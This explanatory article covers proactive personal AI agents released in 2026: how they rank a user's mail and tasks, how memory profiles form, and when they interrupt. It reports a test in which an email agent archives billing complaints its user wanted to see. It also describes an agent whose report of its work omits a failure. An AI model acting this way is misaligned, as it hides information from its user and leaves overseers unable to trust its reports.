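# Personal AI agents that set priorities and steer their users' attention

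## What are personal agents that set priorities, and what do they do today?

A personal AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that has standing access to one person's accounts and works in them on that person's behalf. During 2026 several of the largest technology companies released agents that also decide what their user should look at first. These agents read mail, calendars, files and past conversations, pick out a few matters, and message the user about them without being asked. They act on *priorities*, the order in which a person, or an agent acting for that person, ranks tasks and goals for time and attention. The agent's *provider*, the company that builds or runs it, also influences that order through design choices that the user rarely sees.

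The following example is invented, but based on what providers advertise. A university lecturer has connected an agent to her mail, her calendar and the folder with her book manuscript. Overnight the agent goes through sixty new messages and the next day's appointments. At seven in the morning it sends her a *brief*, a short list of items it has chosen as worth her attention. The list has five items: a student needs a reference by noon, two meetings clash, a journal editor has replied, a travel claim lacks a receipt, and a book chapter is due at the publisher in three weeks. After that the agent interrupts her only once, at twenty to three, because the head of department has moved a four o'clock meeting to three.

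*Steering* means changing what a user notices or does, and the agent has steered her through selection, order, timing and wording. It did not mention most of the sixty messages, and although they are all still in the inbox, she will probably read them less carefully than the ones it mentioned. It put the chapter fifth, below a travel claim. The brief arrived before she had settled on a plan for the morning, and the later message arrived while she was writing. Wording matters because "needs a reference by noon" and "has asked for a reference" can describe the same email, but the first is more likely to make her reply.

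An agent can steer its user's attention without saying anything false or having a bad motive. Every brief lists items in some order and arrives at some time, so any agent that sends briefs will steer, just as a good human secretary does by the same means.

An agent that only answers questions also steers its user's attention, because it chooses what to include in an answer, how to order it and how to word it. But the user still chooses the subject and the time. A *proactive agent*, one that starts messages or work without a fresh request each time, makes some or all of those choices itself. Some cases are borderline. A person who asks once for a news digest every morning has chosen the subject and the hour and leaves the agent to choose only the contents, whereas the lecturer never asked about the travel claim.

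Providers argue that the point of these agents is to act without being asked. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, wrote that with chat a person still has to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do. People who don't know what to ask for get little out of chat. The newsletter Platformer replied by asking how often anyone wants a language model to "tap you on the shoulder."

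Some steering takes the form of a *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that shifts behaviour without removing any option or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. Moving the chapter from fifth place to first would be a nudge. Hiding the travel claim where the lecturer will never find it would be more than a nudge, because it in effect removes an option. Agents also prepare work, which fits the definition badly. If the agent has already drafted the student's reference, sending it takes one tap, while a page of the chapter still takes an hour. Every option is still there, but the relative effort they require has changed a good deal, and a finished draft may well influence the lecturer's choice more than a place at the top of a list.

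### Three senses of what the user wants

Whether the agent ranked the lecturer's morning tasks well depends on what she wants, which can be understood in at least three ways. Her *stated preference* is what she says when asked, which is that the book chapter comes first. Her *revealed preference* is what her behaviour suggests. On most days she answers mail from eight until noon, so an observer would conclude that mail comes first. Her *reflective preference* is what she would endorse after informed thought, for example after reviewing a record of how the last month went, how many of those emails could have waited until the afternoon, and what the publisher does about late chapters.

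On reflection, she might not stand by her stated preference or see the mail as just a bad habit. She could decide that the chapter deserves two hours each morning and the mail the rest. She could also find that her students' questions matter more to her than the book, and that she had been saying the chapter came first because her colleagues expect it. In that case, an agent that holds her to what she said could serve her worse than one that follows her habits.

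*Engagement* is a fourth thing, and it is often confused with the revealed preference. It means measured use, such as opens, clicks, replies and time spent. Providers can collect it easily, but it gives a lopsided picture of what a person does. The agent can record a click when the lecturer taps the item about the reference, but it records almost nothing when she reads the brief, closes the app and writes for three hours. Unless the agent also checks the manuscript, its logs of that morning look much the same as those of a morning when she lost interest.

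### Earlier attempts

The idea of software that sorts a person's work is more than thirty years old. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, a 1994 paper by Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, proposed assistants that would learn a user's habits instead of following rules written by the user or a programmer. They would learn by watching the user work, and from the user's corrections, examples the user gave them, and other people's agents. One prototype learned to prioritise, sort, forward, archive and delete email. For each message, it predicted what the user would do and compared its confidence in that prediction with two thresholds the user had set. If its confidence was above the "do-it" threshold, the agent acted on its own. If its confidence was between that and a lower "tell-me" threshold, it offered a suggestion, and below both it did neither. Maes expected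 users to gradually trust the agent more as they saw its suggestions turn out right.

Most people encountered a cruder proactive assistant, the Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97. It usually appeared as an animated paperclip that the public called Clippy. It monitored what the user was doing and interrupted with offers of help, most famously with writing a letter. Many users loathed it, and they often complained that it repeated offers they had already turned down. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. It relied mainly on timing, one of the four means of steering. It had little to select from because it had information about what was happening in an Office program but none about the user's deadlines or correspondence.

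Language models removed that limit, and OpenAI was early to build on the change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (25 September 2025) announced a preview for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. Each night ChatGPT went through the user's saved memory, chat history and feedback, researched what seemed relevant, and presented the results in the morning as illustrated cards. Users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default. They could rate a card with a thumb up or down, or write in what they wanted the next day. The number of cards was limited, and each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. OpenAI presented this as a design that would not "keep you scrolling". OpenAI also reported that many of the college students who tried Pulse before the launch began to find it useful once they started telling ChatGPT what they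 wanted to see.

OpenAI had planned to extend Pulse to the cheaper Plus plan and eventually to everyone, but retired it in June 2026 while it was still limited to Pro. On its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI concluded that proactive features are most useful when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". That fits what the students had reported, but the evidence is thin, and OpenAI published no figures with it. OpenAI also argued that "strong engagement" with scheduled tasks inside Pulse showed that people valued a dedicated place for proactive work. Engagement shows that people used the tasks, but not whether their days went better.

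In place of Pulse, OpenAI told people to set up a scheduled task, for instance by asking ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their chats and emails. This left more of the initiative to the user. Three months later, OpenAI released a product that, like Pulse, looks for things to do without being asked.

### The agents on offer in December 2026

Meta announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse is designed to be more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it will take projects off people's hands and turn long-term goals into action plans. OpenAI's dots followed at the company's developer conference on 29 September. A dot is an agent with its own cloud computer and browser. According to OpenAI, quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents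 work for* (2026), it "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading connected apps with read-only tools. On 21 October Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small business owners (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Google's Daily Brief, a feature of the Gemini apps, is the most limited of the four. It summarises what is coming up and suggests next steps.

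| Agent | What it reads | When it checks | What it sends unasked | Who can use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Mail and other apps the user connects; past conversations | Around the clock, also with the app closed | Suggestions and offers to do a task | People in the US, Canada, the UK and the EU | Meta |
| dots | Connected apps, out of more than 4,000; ChatGPT memory | Around the clock, between conversations | Finished work, proposed next steps, updates | Adults on Plus and Pro; business and enterprise customers | Reynar |
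| Claude Duet | Connected apps; memory from the Claude app | Each morning, then through the day | A morning brief; a message when something needs the user | US subscribers to Pro and Max, by waitlist | Anthropic |
| Daily Brief | Mainly Gmail, Google Calendar and Gemini chats | Daily | A brief in two parts | US adults with a paid plan, in English (as of June 2026) | Google |

In the commentary *Profoundly Proactive*, M. G. Siegler (2026), an investor who had been trying out Muse and dots, also names GrokBot, Copilot and the startup Instinct as agents of this kind. Instinct messaged its users from the start with ideas about what it could do for them. Siegler thinks such messages will make this generation of assistants succeed, because people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing. Siegler also warns that users will switch the service off if it sends too many messages or if the messages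 show too much knowledge of them. Siegler found that Muse and dots had struck the balance well so far, though this is one enthusiast's early impression.

The four products differ a good deal in how much they control when users hear from them. Users have to open Daily Brief from the sidebar of the Gemini app. Duet sends its brief and then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page, "goes quiet until something needs you". Dots can reach people wherever they are. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 28 October announced a test in which US Pro subscribers' dots can text them, including with messages they did not ask for. Meta designed Muse to feel like messaging another person, and users can talk to it inside WhatsApp. A message among those from friends and family is harder to leave unread than a card in a sidebar.

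The agents' messages range from reminders to new ideas. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and one that notices that a recently bought television now sells for $300 less and prepares a refund request for the user's approval. Reynar reports that an early tester's dot noticed an invoice the tester had forgotten to send. In all of these examples, the agent serves an aim the user plainly already had. That is less clear in the publicity image for Muse that accompanies The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, where the agent mentions that Halloween is coming up and offers to order costumes. The user may already have had costumes in mind, but if not, the agent has added a purchase to the user's list.

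Access widened quickly over the autumn. Muse has a free tier, which the other three lack. Siegler noted in late October that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after launch. It reached the UK on 24 November, according to Levytam (2026) in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the opening in the EU on 7 December. OpenAI at first limited dots to its more expensive plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide.

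Some of these agents are turned on or made available by default, which is itself a nudge to use them. Google turns on Daily Brief automatically for people who meet its conditions, which include having connected their Google apps and switched on Gemini's memory. They can then turn it off. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that dots became available from 18 November in eligible enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opted out, though each employee still has to create one.

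The layout of a brief also fixes part of the order in advance. Google divides its brief into "Top of mind", for timely items mostly from mail, calendar and chats, and "Looking ahead", for longer-term goals. The student would appear in the first part of the lecturer's brief, and the lecturer's own chapter, due in three weeks, quite possibly in the second. Many items from mail and calendar are other people's requests, so this layout tends to put those ahead of the user's own projects.

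Anthropic's product page has a sample brief for the owner of a small chain of cafés. The brief lists five items without explaining their order. The first is a job candidate whose other offer expires at six that evening, followed by a contract renewal worth $410,000, a health permit that needs a $640 fee, and a meeting with investors. The last item is 27 wrong delivery orders from the weekend, 19 of them from one branch, with refunds already drafted. An owner who cared most about keeping customers might have wanted to see the wrong orders first, and to call the branch before refunding anyone.

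## How does an agent work out what is important to its user?

To produce a list like the café owner's, an agent has to reduce thousands of messages, appointments and old conversations to a few lines. It collects signals from the apps the user has connected, retrieves what it remembers about the user, generates candidate items, scores them, cuts the list to length and writes up what remains. An item can disappear at any of these steps, and the agent sets aside most of the user's mail before scoring anything.

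Some signals come from outside the user's own records. For Pulse, OpenAI also used news and trends, including topics related to what the user had explored before, to balance the familiar with the new.

In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent they built at Microsoft to find an office worker's unfinished tasks and carry them out. The agent first profiles the worker's role and projects from recent, dated records. Then it searches mail, chat, calendar and files from a set period for direct requests, promises the worker made, follow-ups and action items from meetings. It leaves out announcements that call for no action, tasks that clearly belong to somebody else, and automated notices that create no real obligation. It records each remaining task with a summary, an excerpt from the source, a due date marked as stated or inferred, and scores for urgency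 and impact. Ordinary program code then ranks the tasks by urgency, impact and effort.

AutoBuddy also drops any task without evidence from the period. This is sensible because a language model might otherwise invent obligations, but it means the agent can rank only tasks that have left a record.

Poor wording at the last step can undo some of this care. If the record marks a due date as inferred but the agent writes only "due Friday" in the brief, the user can't tell whether somebody set that date or the agent guessed it.

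### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Scoring is the step with the longest history, and Google published an unusually exact method for it. In 2010 it launched Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that separates important mail from the rest. Users disagree about what is important, and Google wanted the feature to work without asking them to label anything. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater (2010), in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, therefore defined importance as a prediction of what the user would do:

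p = Pr(a ∈ A, T_min < t < T_max | f, s)

Here *a* is the user's action on a message, and *A* is the set of actions that count as signs of importance, such as opening it, replying, or correcting its label by hand. *t* is the delay between delivery and action, *f* is the features of the message, and *s* means that the user has had a chance to see the message. The lower time limit, under 24 hours, gave people a chance to react. The upper limit, measured in days, limited the data Google had to store and process.

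The system used many hundreds of features. Some were social, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. Others concerned content (a recent term in the subject line), the thread (whether the user started it) and the labels that the user's own filters applied. Two logistic regressions, a standard method for turning a weighted sum into a probability, then produced the prediction together:

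z = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The system learned the weights *g* from everybody's mail and the weights *w* from one user's. It held *g* fixed while updating *w*, so the personal weights recorded only how that user differed from everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared model gives a learned society's newsletter a score of −0.4, which alone would mean a probability of 40%. The lecturer always opens it, so her personal weights add 1.5, raising the total to 1.1 and the probability to 75%.

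The prediction error is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if she opens the newsletter again, and 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 if she ignores it. The system adjusted the weights in the direction of the error, by more for larger errors, and did not change them when the error was within a set tolerance. Manual corrections counted for more than clicks.

The probability alone doesn't determine the cutoff between important and unimportant mail. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users differed hugely in how much important mail they wanted, and that this preference couldn't be inferred from their actions. Many people also opened mail that was interesting but not important. The system therefore gave each user a personal threshold and shifted it at once when the user kept correcting labels in the same direction.

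The method was right about 80% of the time by its own definition of importance. Aberdeen and colleagues also tested it on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The shared model got 45% of these wrong. Personal models reduced the error rate to 38%, and personal thresholds reduced it further to 31%. Users mostly mark messages that the system has misjudged, so these figures overstate the error rate for ordinary mail, but personalisation clearly reduced errors.

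Among Google employees with similar amounts of mail, the roughly 2,000 who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than those who didn't, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported a 15% reduction for Gmail's public users. Both results compare users of the feature with non-users, who may have differed in other ways, and neither shows whether people read the right mail. Priority Inbox predicted revealed preferences, so it would have learned that the lecturer answers students before noon, but nothing about her book.

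### What a language model changes

A language model can interpret the text of a message, so it can judge one from a stranger about a matter that has never come up before. It can also apply rules written in the user's own words, and these rules vary a lot. Participants in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) built their own inbox features. One participant highlighted mail about robotics events, while another extracted deadlines and later added estimates of how long each task would take. Priority Inbox could learn such preferences only indirectly, from clicks, corrections and filters.

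A language model's "urgency 4" has no fixed meaning unless somebody defines it. When Priority Inbox gave a message 75%, anyone with the logs could check whether users acted on about three-quarters of such messages. A good ranking also doesn't determine where the agent should cut the list. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that all the capable models ranked patients well in emergency triage but made different decisions, because each implicitly weighed missed emergencies against false alarms in its own way. That weighting also shifted with the reasoning settings. The paper recommends stating in ordinary language how much each kind of error matters, although models do not follow such instructions exactly. For a brief, the user would have to say how many needless items she would accept to avoid one missed deadline.

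A scoring rule in the agent's instructions can also override what the user asked for. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a test of an email agent for a fictional product manager who wanted to see anything from external customers. The instructions added that the agent's performance depended on how much of the manager's attention went to core work, and that messages about billing complaints would count against it. In one published example, the agent archived all four billing complaints that should have reached the manager.

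### The remembered profile

The same request can matter a lot to one person and very little to another. Agents therefore give the language model a profile of the user, taken from memory, along with the day's mail.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of separate facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore. But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from people who had donated their ChatGPT data, and found that only 4% followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". About half the memories contained psychological information, and 73% of those concerned desires, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. So ChatGPT does record goals when people talk to it about them.

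Most of these memories were faithful. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each one with the user's full history, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but which the user never said.

OpenAI's newer system, which it calls dreaming, relies much more on inference. A background process goes through many conversations and writes a running summary of the user, including preferences the user has only implied. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco will get local suggestions. The process also updates entries over time, so a trip to Singapore planned for July is later listed as a past trip.

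Users can read a summary of this profile, correct it, add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a topic less often but doesn't delete the original source. To remove the information completely, a user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps.

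Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption is hard to see and can affect every later answer. The lecturer's profile might record that she prefers to deal with mail in the morning, though she has never said so and might deny it on reflection. An agent that accepts the entry without question will put mail first.

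OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT correctly used what it remembered, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported the scores. Recall of facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. In OpenAI's examples, the user raises the subject, for instance by asking what to buy for an underwater camera, and ChatGPT has to recall which camera it is. A morning brief is harder because the user hasn't asked anything, so the agent must decide which remembered facts matter that morning.

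An agent can choose among memories by scoring them. A tool in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, scores passages from the user's history and keeps those with at least five points. A passage gets three or four points for an explicit revision, three or four for a complaint or strong emotion, two for a direct statement of preference, and one for an implicit pattern of behaviour. The lecturer's calm remark that her book comes first would score two by itself, so the tool would drop it. An angry message about a late travel refund could be kept if it earned four points for the complaint and one for an implicit pattern of behaviour.

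### How well do the judgments match people's own?

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) compared eleven systems on 231 emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox, using that person's labels as the standard. The stored labels of an email agent already in daily use there gave the right type of message 28% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have been right 57% of the time. Nobody had noticed the problem until someone measured the agent's accuracy. The 28% figure is rough because of how Lucca drew the sample.

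Urgency was difficult to judge even for the language models. Always answering "low" would have been right for 70% of the emails. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model from Google, was right for 65%, and a simple statistical classifier trained on about two hundred of the owner's labels was right for 74%. The sample is too small to rank the better systems with confidence, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

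The ranking changed when Lucca looked at what the agent would do with each email. Of 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, the classifier would have ignored 12 and the smaller Gemma 4 model only 3. But 19 of the 24 tasks that this Gemma model created were useless. As in emergency triage, which system is better depends on how the user weighs a missed email against a useless task.

Two other people labelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. They agreed closely with the owner about the type of each message, but hardly better than chance about whether it needed a reply. This suggests that whether an email needs a reply depends largely on information outside the message, about the owner's relationships and plans. For example, the best language model correctly inferred the sender's relationship to the owner from the text for 60% of emails. For senders who had appeared before,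 looking up the owner's earlier label was right almost 99% of the time.

The wording of the question mattered too. One model, Jev, recognised ignorable mail with 78% accuracy when it chose between two defined options, but with 68% when it had to give only a probability. In a larger and deliberately difficult set of emails, Lucca asked models to assign messages to the owner's projects. Adding a one-line description of each project raised one model's accuracy from 28% to 68%. The lecturer could write such descriptions in ten minutes.

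A model's rankings can also depend on the order in which it receives the candidates. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) measures this by shuffling the same list several times and comparing the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) placed the correct item first, tenth or twentieth in a list of products. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, ranked it noticeably better when it came first. An agent that lists the newest mail first when it passes the inbox to a model may therefore favour that mail. Scoring each item separately avoids the problem. The problem has also shrunk. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, found that larger models and step-by-step reasoning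 reduce it significantly.

Other tests use invented users, which lets researchers control what the agent could have known. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a phone with 3,051 recorded events and 130 requests that left out details. An agent could infer some of these details from the record, such as the user's usual restaurant, but had to ask for others, such as how many people were coming to dinner. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, got 76% of the inferable details right and 51% of the others, fewer than half of which it had asked for. Real users' preferences may be harder to infer, because the researchers edited the record wherever it did not show a clear preference. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people judged whole interventions and accepted at most 73% of any model's responses. Poor timing was among the most common faults.

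Strong models now find tasks much more easily. Chen and colleagues ran AutoBuddy with 17 language models on 120 tasks in a simulated company. The three models that were worst at finding tasks missed between 32 and 60 of them, whereas the strongest lost most of their points in carrying tasks out. The experiment didn't test how well AutoBuddy ranked tasks, because the agent had to attempt every task it had correctly found. The other tests also don't show whether an agent can put a whole morning's list in the order its user would endorse on reflection.

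### When the agent reports on its own work

Chen and colleagues compared the simulated workspace before and after each task, and an email counted only if it reached the right mailboxes. The agent's own report of the outcome (done, blocked, needs confirmation or failed) counted for at most a tenth of the task's score. Most users of commercial agents have no such comparison and rely on the agent's report.

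That matters for priorities because an agent's report on yesterday's work helps to determine today's list. Suppose the lecturer's agent drafts the student's reference but cannot open the student's transcript. It reports "reference drafted" without mentioning the transcript. The report is true, but the letter is weaker than the lecturer would have wanted, and the task now looks finished. The agent therefore never considers including the transcript in the next brief, although asking the student for it may have been the one thing only the lecturer could do.

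### Urgent, important and unrecorded

An item is urgent if it soon loses its value when nobody acts, and important if it contributes a lot to what the user cares about. Automatic labels tend not to separate the two. In *Argo*, Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to label 8,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. The model rated each email's priority from one to five and separately marked whether it was urgent. More than 96% of the high-priority emails were also marked urgent. Perhaps most of the important mail senior managers receive is urgent, or perhaps the model used deadlines as its main sign of importance. We can't tell which from this study, because the researchers used GPT-4.1's labels as their standard and did not ask the recipients. Ray and colleagues point out that a system could use such overlaps to save money by skipping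 some labels once it has assigned others.

Priority Inbox had a similar bias, since it learned only from actions users took within a few days of a message's delivery. It did not learn from a user returning to a message after thinking about it for a month.

The following invented example shows how this affects a single morning. The lecturer has five things she could attend to, and her brief has room for three. The scores run from zero to five and are the ones she herself would give after thinking about it. The example leaves out effort to keep the arithmetic short.

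| Item | Trace in her records | Urgency | Importance | Sum | Sum with importance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the amended publishing contract by five today | Mail from the publisher | 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Comment on a colleague's grant application by Friday | Mail and a shared file | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Answer a student who wants to move tomorrow's meeting | Mail and calendar | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
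| Renew library books by Monday | Automated notice | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Take up the cello again | None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A user might decide that the cello is important to her and tell nobody. None of her messages mention it and no appointment depends on it, so the agent doesn't consider it. The agent generates four other candidates and sends her three of them, a contract, a grant application and a student. Her behaviour would only mislead the agent, since she hasn't played for eleven years. In the terms of *iPrefBench*, the agent could learn that the cello matters to her only by asking.

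Suppose she now tells the agent about her cello goal and it enters her profile. The goal still has to become a candidate for the brief. AutoBuddy looks for requests and commitments from a set period, so it might not list the cello next month. Pulse could have listed it, because it drew topics from memory. In OpenAI's example, a user who loves tomatoes gets advice on which variety to grow. But even as a candidate, the cello scores five and comes fourth, and the brief includes only the top three.

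Doubling the weight of importance lifts the item that can wait to third place in the lecturer's brief, but it pushes out the student, who needs an answer today. She could instead ask the agent to reserve a place in every brief for something that can wait, and accept a brief of four lines. She is unlikely to think of that unless she notices what is missing, and every morning she spends on the other items gives the agent more evidence that they are what she cares about.

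## When should an agent interrupt, and when should it stay silent?

An agent that has judged an item important still has to decide when to mention it. When the head of department moved a meeting forward to three o'clock that afternoon, the lecturer's agent interrupted her writing to tell her. If the agent had saved the news for the next morning's brief, she would have missed the meeting. A reminder about her library books would have broken her concentration just as badly, but it could have waited.

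Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, worked out how to weigh these costs in two papers from 1999. In simplified form, an agent should interrupt when

p × d > c

Here *p* is the chance that the user needs to know now, *d* is what she loses by learning late, and *c* is what she loses by being interrupted. Both losses can conveniently be measured in minutes of her time.

If an interruption takes five minutes of the lecturer's time, and she loses an hour when she learns late about something she needed, the threshold for interrupting is 5 ÷ 60, or 0.083. The agent tells her about an item she has a 10% chance of needing, because the alert saves six minutes on average and takes five. An item with a 5% chance would save only three minutes, so it waits for the brief. Because the threshold is so low, an agent that follows the rule perfectly may still send nine needless alerts for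 every useful one.

The result is sensitive to small errors in *c*. Twenty alerts at 10% save the lecturer one minute each, or twenty minutes in total. If each interruption really takes up seven minutes of her time, she loses twenty minutes overall from the same alerts.

### Estimating the costs and the chances

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, started from four possible outcomes. The agent acts or does nothing, and in each case the user either wanted the action or didn't. Once each outcome has a value, there is one probability at which acting and doing nothing are equally good:

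p* = cost of a needless action ÷ (cost of a needless action + net gain from a wanted one)

For the lecturer, a needless alert wastes five minutes and a needed one saves 60 − 5 = 55, so p* is again 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. The threshold rises to 25% if she is deep in the chapter and an interruption takes fifteen minutes from her. It falls to about 4% if she is in a hurry and late news would set her back two hours.

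Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. His test system, LookOut, read each email its user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the chance that the user wants the action is in the middle of the range. Suppose an agent could reschedule one of the lecturer's clashing meetings. Rescheduling gains her ten minutes if she wants it and loses her twenty if she doesn't, while asking gains her eight if she wants it and loses her two if she doesn't. The agent should do nothing if the chance that she wants it is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 90%, and act if it is above 90%. Maes's email agent had two similar thresholds, which the user had to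 choose. LookOut could calculate them from the values of the outcomes, or let the user set them directly.

Asking the user a question is also an interruption, so LookOut didn't wait indefinitely for an answer. If the user didn't respond, it waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It also delayed its offers, because an offer that arrived before the user had finished reading a message would be a distraction even if the user wanted it. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that they waited longer after longer messages, up to a limit.

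Most people eventually check their mail without a prompt, so an alert is worth only the delay it prevents. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, therefore calculated an alert's value by multiplying the user's rate of loss from delay by the time until she would have looked anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lecturer loses a minute for every minute a message goes unread. If she would next open her mail in an hour, an alert saves her six minutes on average. If she would open it in twenty minutes, the alert saves two and isn't worth sending. Real losses don't build up this evenly. For example, news of a moved meeting is worth a lot before the meeting and little afterwards.

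How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the user is doing, which the system must estimate. Horvitz and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain clues into probabilities. The clues included the calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the program in use, and keyboard and mouse activity. If the network gives a 70% chance that the lecturer is writing and would lose ten minutes to an alert, and a 30% chance that she is browsing and would lose one, her expected loss is 7.3 minutes.

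But somebody has to supply the ten and the one. Horvitz and colleagues were still working on how to assess such costs when they published. They had made more progress on estimating urgency. The system's estimates correlated at 0.9 with scores that one of them gave 200 emails by hand, although the test covered only one person's mail, and that person had helped design the system. An agent that sees only mail and calendar has less information for estimating *c* than their prototype had. For example, an empty hour in the lecturer's calendar looks the same whether she is writing or having coffee.

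Their method also gives a reason to send a brief. Five items at 5% save the lecturer three minutes each, which isn't enough for any one of them to justify an interruption, but together they save fifteen. If one message listing all five takes up eight minutes of her time, because it takes longer to read than a single alert, she gains seven. This sum treats the items as independent, so if three of them were emails about the same meeting, it would count much of the same benefit three times.

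Later researchers called programs of this kind attention management systems. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) quotes Bailey and Konstan's definition of such a system as one that balances the user's need for minimal disruption against "the application's need to efficiently deliver information". Horvitz's balance, by contrast, weighs only gains and losses to the user. A shop's app may need to announce a sale even if the user loses nothing by missing it. A provider that counts this need as part of *d* will allow more alerts.

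### Why each alert makes the next one more expensive

One interruption takes a few minutes out of the lecturer's morning, but ten may leave her without a stretch long enough to work on her chapter. Needless alerts also make her less attentive to the others. If the agent sends twenty alerts, each with a 10% chance of being needed, about eighteen will be needless, and after dismissing most of those she may well leave the next one unread. At worst she turns the agent off, as Siegler warned, and loses the useful alerts too.

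A simple formula shows how this limits the number of alerts. Let each interruption cost five minutes plus a tenth of a minute for every alert sent that day. With *n* alerts at 10%, the lecturer's total gain in minutes is

n × (6 − 5 − 0.1n) = n − 0.1n²

With five alerts she gains two and a half minutes, the most she can get. With ten she gains nothing, and with twenty she loses twenty minutes. An agent that assessed each alert separately, at five minutes apiece, would approve all twenty.

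One remedy is an interruption budget, which limits how often the agent may interrupt in a given period. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a meeting of researchers in March, proposes this among other mechanisms. The participants wanted agents to show "calibrated initiative", meaning that an agent should decide whether to step in based on timing, confidence, stakes and how easily the user can undo an action. They also proposed that agents explain "why now". In the lecturer's case, this could reveal that the agent had assumed she was free.

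A strict budget of five alerts would block a sixth even if it were about the moved meeting. Raising the threshold with each alert avoids this. Under the formula above, the fifth alert adds 5.9 minutes to the total time lost, so it needs at least a 9.8% chance of mattering. The sixth needs 10.2% and the twentieth 14.8%. The moved meeting is almost certain to matter, so an alert about it would pass at any point in the day.

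### What interruptions do to people

All the costs so far are invented. Experiments with people show that real ones are hard to measure, partly because people adapt.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager answering a full inbox. Each participant answered three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions about personnel or about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

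Participants took 22.8 minutes to finish a set without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes to finish one with them, excluding the time spent on the interruptions. They made no more errors when interrupted and were just as polite, though they tended to write slightly shorter emails. But they rated their stress at 9.5 and 9.1 out of 20 in the interrupted sets, compared with 6.9 without interruptions, and also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues concluded that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this puts them under more strain.

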